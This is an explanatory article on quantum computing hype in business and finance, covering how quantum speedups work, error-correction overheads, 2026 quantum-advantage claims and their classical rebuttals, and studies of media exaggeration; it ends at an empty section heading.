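# Quantum computing hype in business and finance, and its parallels with cryptocurrency and AI

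## What is a quantum computer, and what counts as hype about one?

A quantum computer calculates using the behaviour of matter and light at the scale of atoms and single photons. Physicists proposed the idea around 1980 as a way to simulate nature. Interest spread well beyond physics after 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly and so break widely used encryption. Today's machines are still experimental. They have outperformed ordinary computers only on specialised tasks, which researchers mostly chose because they are hard to simulate, not because they are useful. Even so, governments alone had invested about $10 billion by April 2025, and companies, banks and consultancies predict changes in finance, medicine and logistics.

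### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

An ordinary computer, which physicists call classical, stores information in bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes resemble probabilities but can be negative. Measuring a qubit, or reading it out, produces a 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The chance of each result is the square of its amplitude.

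Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every further qubit doubles the number, so describing 100 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes. This doubling gave rise to the popular picture of a machine that tests all possible answers in parallel. For *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026), Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues interviewed twelve people, nearly all in the Netherlands, who work around quantum technology but did not train in it. They included officials, funders, journalists, ethicists and start-up staff. One of them compared a quantum calculation to walking all the paths of a labyrinth at the same time.

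A search with two qubits shows what is wrong with the picture. The search is the smallest case of an algorithm that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose a prize is in box 10, one of four boxes labelled 00 to 11, and the machine has a circuit that recognises the right box.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Chance of reading 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal superposition | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 25% |
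| After one run of the checking circuit | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | 25% |
| After interference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The checking circuit acts on all four boxes in one run and flips the sign of the right one's amplitude. Although the machine has in a sense "tried" every box, measuring it at this point would give one at random, because the square of −½ is ¼, the same as for the empty boxes. The next step replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The average is ¼, so each ½ becomes 0 and the −½ becomes 1. The wrong answers cancel and the right one builds up, which physicists call interference.

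A classical computer would need 2.25 checks on average to find the same box. With longer lists, one round of interference raises the chance of finding the right answer only a little, and the number of rounds needed grows with the square root of the list's length. A list of a million entries takes about 785 rounds, compared with half a million classical checks on average. A machine that could test every answer at once and pick out the right one would need only one round for a list of any length. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this square-root growth for a search of this kind.

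A quantum speedup is a reduction in steps that grows with the size of the problem. Each speedup needs its own algorithm, which uses the structure of the problem to make the wrong answers cancel. The known speedup for factoring is far greater than the one for search. For many everyday computing tasks, nobody knows of a useful speedup, and only some of the business uses that companies advertise have one. One employee of a public funding body told Löffler and colleagues that a quantum computer could take over everything people now use a computer's calculating power for. That is true in the narrow sense that a quantum computer can carry out any ordinary calculation, but without a speedup it would be slower and much more expensive than an ordinary computer.

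### Why the number of qubits says little

Stray heat, vibration or radiation easily disturbs qubits, and operations on them sometimes fail. On good current hardware, an operation on a pair of qubits fails roughly once in a thousand times, while the algorithms that interest companies require millions or billions of operations. Without correction, the errors would make the answer useless long before the algorithm finished.

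Error correction deals with this by spreading the information of one qubit over many. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits, without reading the information they jointly hold, and a classical computer uses the comparisons to work out which errors have occurred. The resulting reliable unit is called a logical qubit, and the error-prone qubits that make it up are called physical qubits. A journalist at a financial newspaper explained this to Löffler and colleagues as sending the whole football squad onto the pitch, reserves included, in the hope that somebody scores. The analogy conveys the extra numbers but leaves out that no single physical qubit carries the information, and that adding qubits helps only if most of them already work well.

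Some arithmetic shows how much this last condition matters. In the surface code, one of the most studied schemes, a logical qubit of size *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. Its error rate shrinks roughly as (*p*/*p*₀) raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2, where *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits and *p*₀ is a threshold of about 1%. Take a target of one error in ten trillion steps:

- If physical qubits fail 0.1% of the time, *d* must be 25, and a logical qubit takes 1,249 physical ones.
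- If they fail 0.5% of the time, *d* must be 87, and a logical qubit takes about 15,000.

A machine with a million physical qubits would therefore hold around 800 logical qubits in one case and 66 in the other. If its error rate were above the threshold, it would hold none, because each added qubit would bring in more errors than the scheme removes. These figures are illustrative. Newer codes need fewer physical qubits, and the calculation leaves out the extra ones needed for operations between logical qubits. But because the number of logical qubits depends so heavily on the error rate, an investor can learn almost nothing about what a machine can do from a record qubit count announced without one. Speed matters too, since each round of correction takes time.

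### Forecasts, mistakes and fraud

Hype presents a technology's benefits, readiness or timing as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Alarmism presents its dangers as greater or nearer than the evidence supports. The philosopher Kristen Intemann pairs the two in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022) and argues that exaggeration by itself cannot be the test. Every prediction goes beyond the data, and funders, officials and investors need predictions. So a forecast that some firm will have a hundred logical qubits by 2030 can be uncertain without being hype. It becomes hype when the speaker claims more confidence than the engineering record supports, or leaves out what would have to go right first.

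According to Intemann, where that happens depends on the audience and on the consequences of being wrong. A physicist who stresses a project's promise in a grant application is writing for other physicists, who can check the claim. The same claim in a brochure for a bank's clients reaches readers who cannot check it, and it may influence what they do with their savings. Hype is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and two fair-minded people may draw the line in different places.

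Fraud is easier to separate from hype, at least in principle, since it normally involves a deliberate falsehood. Intemann's example is Theranos, which said it could run many medical tests on one drop of blood. Another scholar had classed its claims as hype, but Intemann replies that the company had fabricated them, which existing rules already forbid. Hype doesn't require a lie or an intent to mislead, because an article with no false sentences can still leave its readers with a false belief. *Hype in Science Communication* (Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre, 2023) reports on five focus groups with 24 quantum physicists working in the United Arab Emirates. One participant described giving up a fight with an aggressive press office and now letting it hype its articles, while checking the wording line by line so that there would be "not a single false sentence".

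Honest mistakes are harder to tell from hype, because a sincere person can commit either. The difference depends on the evidence available when the person spoke. In 2019 Google announced that its 54-qubit chip had done a calculation that would take a classical supercomputer an estimated 10,000 years. IBM replied that a better classical method would need about two and a half days. If Google's researchers had looked properly for the best classical method and missed it, their figure was an ordinary scientific error. Someone who still quotes 10,000 years without mentioning IBM's reply is hyping. Opinion on the original announcement remains divided. One participant in the focus groups said the research community agreed that Google had contributed notably to hype, above all through this experiment.

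Warnings call for the same care. Intemann discusses a biologist who spoke out against a chemical in baby bottles on thin evidence, and says this may have been right because the possible harm was grave. By that reasoning, a security officer can sensibly urge a bank to adopt post-quantum cryptography (encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum attack) well before anyone knows when the threat will arrive, since replacing encryption takes years. Telling customers that their accounts will soon be exposed would be alarmism, unless evidence about the hardware supported it. Löffler and colleagues also found a vaguer form of alarmism in a start-up employee's fear that connected computing power would let AI decide everything for people, in what the employee called "a digital prison".

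### Exaggerated words and heavy coverage

Researchers use "hype" to mean either an exaggerated or sensational tone, which Löffler and colleagues call "semantic" hype, or a large wave of media coverage, which they call "discursive" hype. The two do not always go together. In *Technology hype, promises, and expectations*, Kari, Lehtonen and colleagues (2023) studied 104 pieces on small modular reactors, a proposed type of factory-built nuclear plant, in Finland's leading daily newspaper. The newspaper ran at most three such pieces a year up to 2017, but 28 in 2021 and 40 in 2022. Its reporters still kept to cautious phrases such as "it is hoped that". Only some editorials and opinion pieces went further, including one that declared "the future belongs to small power plants".

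Kari and colleagues use "discursive" for the wording and measure the surge simply by the amount of attention, so the labels need some care. The distinction is still useful for quantum computing. An exaggerated claim in a newsletter that nobody reads is only semantic hype, while a month of sober articles about one laboratory result is only discursive hype, though it may move more money than the newsletter.

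### Promises that change what gets built

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, treats an expectation as a public statement about a technology's future that attracts money, people or policy whether or not it proves true. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip made an early version of this argument in 1998, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed the field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial that later studies of hype often cite. Drawing on this work, Kari and colleagues say that promises align people, institutions and capital, make a line of research look legitimate and steer investment. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that this matters most before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is undemonstrated and it still needs funding, as has been the case with quantum computing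 for decades.

Karami and Cramer (2026), in *The Quantum Hype in the Scientific Sphere*, apply the idea to quantum technology. A broad expectation, such as that quantum machines will speed up drug discovery, spreads from physics into policy and business and leads to narrower expectations about particular pieces of hardware. Governments then write programmes around these expectations, and scientists shape their proposals to fit. Karami and Cramer regard the European Union's Quantum Flagship, a large research programme, as a hype-driven agenda, but they insist that not every expectation is hype. Roberson, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the journey of technology hype in the field of quantum technology*, argue that expectations helped quantum research win support and then exposed it to debate about ethics and about whether it was delivering.

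Kari and colleagues argue that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. It is legitimate if it addresses a problem that people recognise as urgent, and credible if they believe the technology can solve that problem. Much business talk about quantum computing establishes legitimacy but does little to establish credibility. Better medicines and safer portfolios would clearly be welcome, but a presentation can describe these benefits at length without explaining the algorithm that would deliver them.

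Kari and colleagues point out a difficulty with calling a claim hype: a promise that looks excessive today may come true because it attracted investment, so only hindsight can settle whether it was excessive. Intemann instead tests a claim against the evidence available when it is made. Kari and colleagues' objection is much stronger for some claims about quantum computing than for others. Investment can plausibly lower error rates and bring a machine forward by years. It can also fund the search for new algorithms, but it cannot guarantee that a speedup exists, and it will never improve on the square-root speedup of Grover's search.

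### Who gains from attention

The chain of hype starts with researchers. Most of the physicists in the focus groups linked hype to funding; one said a professor who wants a grant "has to jump on the hype train". Others said journal editors notice phrases like "quantum advantage", which means that a quantum computer beats every known classical method at some task. Their universities' press offices want a big story, and one participant said a press release was never published because he refused to let the office exaggerate.

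Hype helps vendors, the firms that build and sell quantum hardware and software, to attract investors, customers and staff. The physicists named Google, IBM and Microsoft as sources of hype, and partly credited their publicity for the money in the field. A minority blamed start-ups that must keep raising funds. One physicist said private companies could make the "wildest PowerPoints" because they are outside the reach of the US securities regulator. This does not apply to vendors whose shares trade on a stock exchange. People who work for the same vendor can also want different things. A start-up employee told Löffler and colleagues that, given the choice, "the quantum computer would never be realised", because the job would end with the research.

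The motives of corporate innovation teams, the groups inside banks and other large firms that try out new technology, are less well documented, and Löffler and colleagues found such companies hard to reach. A quantum trial probably helps a team argue for next year's budget and makes its employer look forward-thinking to clients and recruits, whatever the trial finds.

*The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) describes intermediaries, such as consultancies and market analysts, that specialise in producing and selling knowledge about the future. Customers come to them because a technology's prospects are uncertain. The best-known product of this kind is the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which a technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and later recovers. Kari and colleagues consider the curve simplistic,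 but note that firms adjust their behaviour when they expect a technology to follow it, so the curve affects the pattern it describes.

The financial reporter whom Löffler and colleagues interviewed said that a quantum story has to interest as many people as possible, because the newspaper does not write for the small number of quantum scientists. Retail investors, private individuals who buy shares with their own money, have a reason to pass along good news about a quantum stock they already own, because they gain when its price rises. Those who buy late depend on everyone before them having described the machine correctly. One of the physicists saw investors as possible victims of hype and thought that scientists could be the ones misleading them.

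## Which business uses have evidence behind them?

Each quantum speedup needs its own algorithm, so a business use has evidence behind it only if the company's version of the problem meets that algorithm's conditions and the saving is large enough to make up for slow hardware. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people usually start from an important problem, such as routing a delivery fleet, and look for a quantum algorithm to solve it. The search seldom succeeds, because quantum speedups depend on particular mathematical patterns that most practical problems lack. Kammerlander and colleagues, who work at Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several universities, recommend starting instead from the known speedups and asking which practical problems fit them.

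### The break-even point for a quadratic speedup

A proven speedup can still be useless if each quantum step is slow. Suppose a problem takes *N* steps on a classical computer and √*N* on a quantum computer, a quadratic speedup. If each classical step takes time *t*c and each quantum step takes *t*q, the total times are *N* × *t*c and √*N* × *t*q. These are equal at the crossover point, *N* = (*t*q/*t*c)². The classical computer finishes first on smaller problems.

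If a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a classical step takes 1 nanosecond, the ratio is a million, so the crossover point is at 10¹² classical steps. Both machines then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. But a company would split a search this large across many processors. With 1,000 of them, the classical side completes a step every picosecond on average. This raises the crossover point to 10¹⁸ steps, where both sides take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Adding quantum computers helps less, because 1,000 of them sharing a Grover search finish only about 32 times sooner than one.

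Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, also set a limit of a million seconds for a useful calculation. They compared a single classical chip, with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 processor, to a hypothetical quantum computer well beyond today's, with 10,000 logical qubits and operations that take 10 microseconds. They calculated that for a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup to outperform the chip within the limit, each step could contain at most a fifth of one low-precision multiplication.

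A step with one low-precision multiplication breaks even after about two months. By the same formula, a step with one 32-bit integer multiplication breaks even after about ten years, and a step with a hundred of them after a thousand years. In December 2023 Matthias Troyer, who led Microsoft's quantum computing work, gave a similar estimate of centuries or even millennia for problems big enough to be useful, in an interview with Gent for *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check*. Larger speedups leave room for more work per step, 45,800 low-precision multiplications if the speedup is cubic and 2.8 million if it is quartic.

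Hoefler and colleagues chose assumptions that favoured the quantum computer, and they say their conclusions would hold even if hardware improved by several orders of magnitude. That claim is a little strong, because the break-even time falls with the square of the quantum step time. A machine 1,000 times faster than the one they imagined could do 200,000 multiplications per step and still break even with a single chip. Against 1,000 chips the limit would be 200, which again leaves little room for a realistic problem. Better quantum hardware could therefore change the result, but only if it improves much faster than the classical computing a company can rent.

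Loading data is a separate difficulty. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their imagined quantum computer could read about 1 gigabit of data per second, 10,000 times less than the classical chip. Loading a terabyte of customer records would take it more than two hours. The classical chip could read them in under a second and search them as they arrived. So quantum computers suit problems with little data that need an enormous amount of calculation.

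| Use | Best known speedup | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking RSA and elliptic-curve encryption | Exponential, or close to it | A large error-corrected machine |
| Simulating how a quantum system changes over time | Exponential over exact classical methods | Classical approximations must fail |
| Finding a molecule's lowest energy | Possibly exponential in some cases | A good starting guess |
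| Search and optimisation | Quadratic in general, larger for a few structured problems | Quick checks and little data |
| Monte Carlo pricing and risk | Quadratic | A need for extreme accuracy |
| Machine learning on ordinary data | None proved in general | For some linear algebra, compact data and a short answer |

### Code-breaking

The evidence is strongest for codebreaking. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being hard. Shor's algorithm turns the recovery into a search for the period of a repeating function, which a quantum computer can find using interference.

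The best classical method that Kammerlander and colleagues list for factoring is the general number field sieve. The largest number publicly factored with it has 829 bits and took roughly 2,700 core-years (one processor core working for 2,700 years). The formula for the sieve's growth implies that a 2,048-bit number, a common size in practice, would take around 200 billion times as much work. A straightforward version of Shor's quantum algorithm needs only about 15 times as many operations for the longer number as for the shorter. Kammerlander and colleagues call this speedup "superpolynomial" because the sieve takes somewhat less than exponential time. They rate the speedup as exponential for elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys. General classical attacks on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

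*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) finds strong evidence for a quantum advantage in factoring, based on Shor's proof and the sustained difficulty of classical approaches, but nobody has proved that a fast classical method cannot exist. The quantum computer needed does not exist yet, and experts and businesses disagree widely about when it will arrive. For a law-abiding company, the main consequence of quantum code-breaking is the cost of moving to post-quantum cryptography.

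### Molecules and materials

The electrons in a molecule can be in superpositions, so the number of amplitudes in an exact classical description grows exponentially with the size of the system, just as 100 qubits take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes. A quantum computer doesn't have to write the amplitudes down, because its qubits can represent the electrons. The number of steps it needs to simulate how the system changes over time grows modestly with the system's size, while the computing resources needed by exact classical methods grow exponentially. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising field for quantum computers.

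Chemists, however, often want a molecule's ground state, its lowest-energy arrangement of electrons, which helps them predict how the molecule will react. Physicists believe that finding ground states is hard in general even for quantum computers. *The vast world of quantum advantage* contrasts this with cooling a system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower. Quantum computers can do that efficiently, and classical computers cannot unless a widely held conjecture is false. For ground states, quantum algorithms work well when chemists can supply a starting guess close to the answer, but a molecule whose ground state is easy to guess may also be easy to approximate classically. Kammerlander and colleagues place ground-state energy among the problems for which researchers have a promising algorithm but still need to identify families of concrete cases that are too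 hard for classical computers.

Philipp Harbach, who worked on digital innovation at the German drug and chemicals company Merck KGaA, told Gent in 2023 that most of the company's chemistry problems involve screening large numbers of molecules quickly, and that "approximations are sufficient" for these. He thought highly accurate calculations could be very useful for other tasks, such as designing catalysts. The commercial case for using quantum computers in chemistry therefore depends on finding products whose design is limited by inaccurate simulation, a much smaller group than all drugs and materials.

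Today's hardware also falls far short of what these uses require. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), broad practical advantage in chemistry, materials science and cryptography is likely to take between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. IBM's best-known experiment of July 2026 used a few thousand.

### Search and optimisation

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup over trying every candidate answer in any search where a computer can check whether a candidate is right. In a business, the candidates might be delivery routes or staff rosters. Good classical software uses the structure of the problem to rule out huge numbers of candidates at once, so Grover's speedup is over a method that a competent planner would not use. Quantum versions of some of these pruning methods exist, but they generally offer a quadratic speedup at best.

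Many proposals for today's quantum computers rely on heuristics, procedures that often find good answers but don't guarantee them. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that beating classical methods on selected examples, or at one problem size, does not establish a quantum speedup. A trial in which a quantum heuristic beats a company's existing scheduling program might only show that the program was poor.

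A few optimisation problems allow more than a quadratic speedup. Kammerlander and colleagues include one called optimal polynomial intersection, where the task is to find a polynomial whose values fall within given sets at as many points as possible. The problem resembles decoding error-correcting codes, and nobody has yet turned a fleet-routing problem into it.

### Monte Carlo methods for pricing and risk

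Banks often estimate the price of a financial contract with a Monte Carlo method, which simulates thousands or millions of random market paths and averages the payoffs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so an estimate ten times more accurate takes 100 times as many paths. A quantum algorithm called amplitude estimation needs only about ten times as much work for the same improvement. This quadratic speedup is proven, and it applies in principle to a calculation that banks run every day.

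This is less useful than it sounds, because the quantum computer only becomes faster at very high precision. With the step times used above, a millisecond and a nanosecond, the two machines take equally long when the classical one simulates 10¹² paths. By then the classical estimate has an error of about one millionth of the payoff's standard deviation, or a thousandth of a penny if payoffs typically vary by £10. Market models are nowhere near this accurate, so a bank has little reason to want such precision in the average. Random paths are also independent of each other, so the classical work is easy to divide among processors. With 1,000 of them, the break-even error falls to a billionth of the standard deviation.

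Hoefler and colleagues list faster Monte Carlo simulation among the likely dead ends, at least with current algorithms. Kammerlander and colleagues leave quadratic speedups like this one out of their compendium because they are "often unlikely to overcome the substantial overheads" of early error-corrected machines. Two of the compendium's authors work at JPMorganChase, a bank that would benefit if Monte Carlo were an exception. A much faster quantum computer, or an algorithm that exploits another pattern in a bank's contracts, could change this assessment, but neither exists yet. Troyer told Gent in 2023 that several companies, particularly in finance, had already cut or closed their quantum teams.

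### Machine learning

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting a model to fit a large amount of data, and loading that data into a quantum computer is the first obstacle. Some quantum algorithms for linear algebra, the mathematics behind much of machine learning, run exponentially faster than classical methods on certain problems. According to Kammerlander and colleagues, they do so only when the machine can load the input through a highly structured shortcut and the user needs only a small part of the output. Loading arbitrary data takes time proportional to the amount of data, which may eliminate the exponential advantage. Reading out the whole solution can eliminate it too.

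A quantum speedup can also disappear when someone finds a better classical algorithm, as happened with recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for them that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. Two years later Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found a classical algorithm fast enough to remove the exponential gap. Tang's algorithm relied on a way of sampling the data comparable to the access that the quantum algorithm had assumed.

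A more recent approach builds models out of quantum circuits and trains them like neural networks. *The cost of simulating classically tractable quantum circuits and dynamics* (2026) cites research finding that quantum convolutional neural networks, a leading design, are "effectively classically simulable". Other work it cites asks whether the features that make such models trainable also make them easy to simulate. If they generally do, a company could run the model on an ordinary computer. Quantum models may still help with data from quantum experiments, but few businesses have such data.

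### IBM's three claims of July 2026

In 2026 quantum computers performed calculations that are hard to match on classical computers. None of the prominent demonstrations solved a problem that a company needed solved, and researchers using classical computers matched some of the results within weeks.

On 30 July IBM announced three demonstrations. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents all three and refers readers to the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where researchers post advantage claims and others submit classical methods to beat them. Greene's (2026) *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* described this as a dare to prove IBM wrong, and its summary called the computations "useful".

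IBM carried out the first demonstration with the University of Chicago. IBM (2026) said that 70 logical qubits took about 15 minutes to complete a task that would take leading classical methods an infeasible amount of time. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. The task was to generate random strings of bits with the probabilities set by a complicated circuit, which is a good test of hardware but produces strings that no business needs.

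Manabe, Gu and Pan had by August calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). They projected that producing samples of the same quality would take 10.6 minutes on the same equipment, compared with 16.1 minutes on IBM's machine.

IBM had arranged the 70 qubits in a line and run them through 70 layers of operations. A simulation that follows every qubit forward in time has to store 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues used the circuit's shape to avoid this. They swept along the line from one end to the other, so they never had to hold more than 2³⁵ numbers in a single block. A block of that size takes up 256 gibibytes, which fits in the combined memory of eight graphics processors. IBM had estimated that the largest block would be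 256 times bigger.

IBM and Chicago responded by joining the ends of the line to make a ring. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new experiment used 64 qubits and produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. Co-authors Manabe, Gu and Pan estimate that their own exact method cannot simulate the ring in practice. Martiel and colleagues accept that better methods and hardware will probably reduce the time a classical simulation takes.

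IBM's phrase "logical qubits" also needs qualification. The machine detected errors without correcting them, and the researchers discarded every run in which it found one, keeping about one run in 2,600. Because it only detected errors, the machine could encode 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones, whereas a single error-corrected logical qubit can take more than a thousand. Discarding runs works for circuits of a few thousand operations, but almost every run of a billion-operation circuit would be discarded. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot scale indefinitely.

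The other two demonstrations simulated idealised magnetic materials. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between IBM and the quantum software company Algorithmiq, describes a 56-qubit simulation in a range where leading classical methods contradict each other. With no exact answer to compare against, the researchers altered the machine's noise and repeated the calculation on other processors. The corrected results differed by at most 0.03. This consistency is reassuring but doesn't prove the results are right, and the researchers call their main correction a heuristic. They also tried a second method, which needs more computation but gives proper error bounds if their model of the noise is accurate.

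IBM (2026) said that no classical method had reliably covered the full range of this problem in its eight months on the tracker. IBM also compared the model to real materials such as catalysts and battery electrolytes, although Barron and colleagues simulated neither. Algorithmiq's co-founder Matteo Rossi said in StorageReview that the model was open to anyone who wants to "try to disprove it classically".

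The remaining claim comes from IBM and the software company Qedma. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) describes how they used up to 74 qubits to study a magnet's behavior under regular pulses. According to IBM (2026), classical methods gave conflicting results at this scale, even on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, while tests on another company's quantum computers supported the result. Physicists may learn something from the work, but the suggested applications, such as superconductors controlled by light, remain distant.

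### How long an advantage lasts

In a different experiment on an IBM processor, the claimed speedup shrank as the classical methods used for comparison improved, although the quantum result stayed the same. The researchers simulated electrons moving along a chain of 60 sites, using 120 qubits and 166 seconds of quantum processing time, and claimed "practical quantum advantage". They first put the speedup at about 3,000 times, then revised it to about 500, measured against a classical program running on 32 virtual processor cores. Another group reduced the gap to 36 times by using graphics processors. *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'* (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026) then showed that at most 120 graphics processors could take less than 166 seconds to calculate all 7,260 quantities that the experiment measured, at a cost of about $30 in cloud time.

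In 2023, IBM researchers reported an experiment on 127 qubits that went beyond the classical simulations they had tried. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes how other researchers soon simulated it faster and more accurately by giving their calculation the same layout as IBM's chip. According to *QSim-Arena* (2026), better classical methods have repeatedly narrowed such claims, and AI agents now help keep the comparisons up to date.

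A table on the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page includes a test circuit on which quantum and classical machines are close in speed. IBM's quantum computer and a supporting laptop-class processor found the answer in 830 seconds, and the software company BlueQubit found the same answer with a single graphics processor in 2,400 seconds. A better program could remove a threefold difference, and a result at one problem size doesn't show how the gap grows. IBM counts 30 submissions to the tracker and says the field should settle its claims through this kind of back-and-forth between quantum and classical researchers. The company deserves credit for giving its critics the material they need.

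### Quantinuum's game

A demonstration by Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, is safe from this kind of reversal. *Game On* (Swayne, 2026) reported in September on its "complement sampling game". A referee picks half of all bit strings of a given length and prepares a quantum state in an equal superposition of them. The player receives the state and must name a string from the other half.

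Suppose the referee picks 00 and 01 from the two-bit strings. The player's state then has amplitudes of 0.71 for those strings and zero for 10 and 11, an average of 0.35. Subtracting each amplitude from twice the average, as in Grover's search, gives zero for 00 and 01 and 0.71 for 10 and 11, so a measurement always yields a correct answer. A classical player can only measure the state, learn one string to avoid, and guess. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, this strategy averages a third of a point on two-bit strings. On 37-bit strings, the longest Quantinuum used, it averages less than a hundred-billionth of a point when the referee picks a random half of them.

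Quantinuum's machine beat the best possible classical score in a game using as many as 55 qubits. Mathematicians can prove the classical limit, so no better program will overturn the result. But the proof concerns what a player can do after receiving a quantum state, and no business would receive its problem in that form. The test also requires trust in parts of the equipment, because the referee and the player are both part of the experiment. The test's likely use is checking quantum computers.

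### Problems without special structure

The speedups for code-breaking and simulation rely on patterns, such as the repeating function in Shor's algorithm. In November 2026, a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, established how much a quantum computer can gain without a pattern to use. Swayne (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, verified it.

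The theorem is about how many times an algorithm reads its input. The input is like a long row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1 at random, and the algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about their contents. For all but a small share of such rows, a classical computer can estimate how likely a quantum algorithm is to answer yes by opening a number of boxes that is at most a fixed power of the number of quantum reads. The quantum advantage in number of reads therefore cannot be exponential on typical random inputs, though it can still be quadratic or perhaps somewhat larger.

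The theorem doesn't settle every business claim, because it limits reads but not the total time a calculation takes. It also covers only yes-or-no questions, so it does not apply directly to tasks that output long strings, like IBM's sampling experiment. Business data are also rarely random. A retailer's sales records are full of patterns, but a classical program can often use those too. A quantum speedup needs a pattern that only a quantum computer can exploit efficiently. A vendor who promises an exponential speedup for fraud detection or portfolio choice should be able to name that pattern. A customer who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask which published algorithm uses it.

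## Who exaggerates, and how often?

Experts would need a very long time to check every claim in hundreds of texts against known algorithms and hardware, so researchers who measure quantum hype have counted things that are quicker to score, such as striking words, themes, or mentions of benefits and risks. The percentages they report are rarely the share of claims that were wrong.

### How often news stories exaggerate

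Wang and Xu (2025), in *This Emerging Technology is Revolutionary!*, give the most direct estimate of how often news stories about quantum science exaggerate. They searched an archive of 249 American news sources for stories about quantum science from 2022 and 2023 and kept those with "quantum" in the title. After they removed film reviews, newswire press releases and paywalled articles, 192 stories remained. They counted a story as exaggerated if it contained phrases such as "historic breakthrough", "groundbreaking" or "revolutionize". Thirty stories (15.6%) did.

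The two coders agreed closely on which stories qualified, but they were judging vocabulary. By this rule, an article is exaggerated if it calls a Nobel Prize-winning experiment groundbreaking, but not if it calmly reports that banks will soon price contracts on quantum computers. One of the thirty, from the business site Quartz, said that quantum computing could be "the end of cryptography as we know it" and could bring revolution to finance and medicine. There is good evidence for the dramatic claim about cryptography, but very little for the one about finance. The true rate of hype could therefore be higher or lower than 16%.

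Omissions were much more common than grand words. Of the 192 stories, 132 included no doubt or criticism. A forecast can be hype because of what it leaves out, so this figure may matter more than the 16%. Benefits appeared in 147 stories and risks, mostly to encryption, in 47. Wang and Xu do not treat this imbalance as proof of bias, because nobody has measured how experts weigh the benefits of quantum technology against its risks. Giving both equal space might also mislead readers.

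Wang and Xu also conclude that blatant hype was rare, because only six stories combined exaggeration, one-sidedness and oversimplification. This count is hard to accept. Of the 192 stories, at least 100 must have mentioned benefits without risks, and 132 ignored uncertainty, one of the two signs of oversimplification. At least 40 stories must therefore have done both, but they report only six that were both one-sided and oversimplified. The 16% figure does not depend on this calculation.

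Writers with a background in science or technology exaggerated in 19 of their 138 stories (14%), and other writers did so in 11 of 54 (20%). With so few exaggerated stories, this gap could easily be chance. The specialists explained more, giving substantial detail in 64% of their stories, compared with 37% for the others.

*Quantum in the media* (Meinsma, Rothe and colleagues, 2024) analysed a random sample of 385 of the 698 articles about quantum science and technology that six Dutch national newspapers published between 2009 and 2021. It recorded the frames in each article, meaning the aspects of a subject that a writer chooses to emphasise. Benefits appeared in 33% of the articles and risks in 5.5%. When a frame appeared in the headline, subheading or opening of a news report, it was most often a benefit. Ten authors wrote 52% of the sample, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

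The two studies' samples are too different to show that American journalists promote quantum technology twice as much as Dutch ones. Every American story had "quantum" in its title, whereas quantum science or technology was the main subject of only 44% of the Dutch articles, and some of those articles were reviews of films or television programmes. The ratio of articles mentioning benefits to articles mentioning risks was higher in the Dutch sample, at six to one, compared with three to one in the American sample.

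Neither study separates journalists' own claims from those they pass on. After Google's announcement in 2019, the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* reported that, according to Google, "the possibilities are endless in the long term", and mentioned lightning-fast weather forecasts. Olivier Ezratty, who writes about quantum technology, has called quantum weather forecasting "really far-fetched". Someone coding articles for mentions of benefits would count this one whether the newspaper endorsed the claim or only reported it, and the count would not show that the claim came from a company.

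### Tone and themes in newspapers, business reports and government documents

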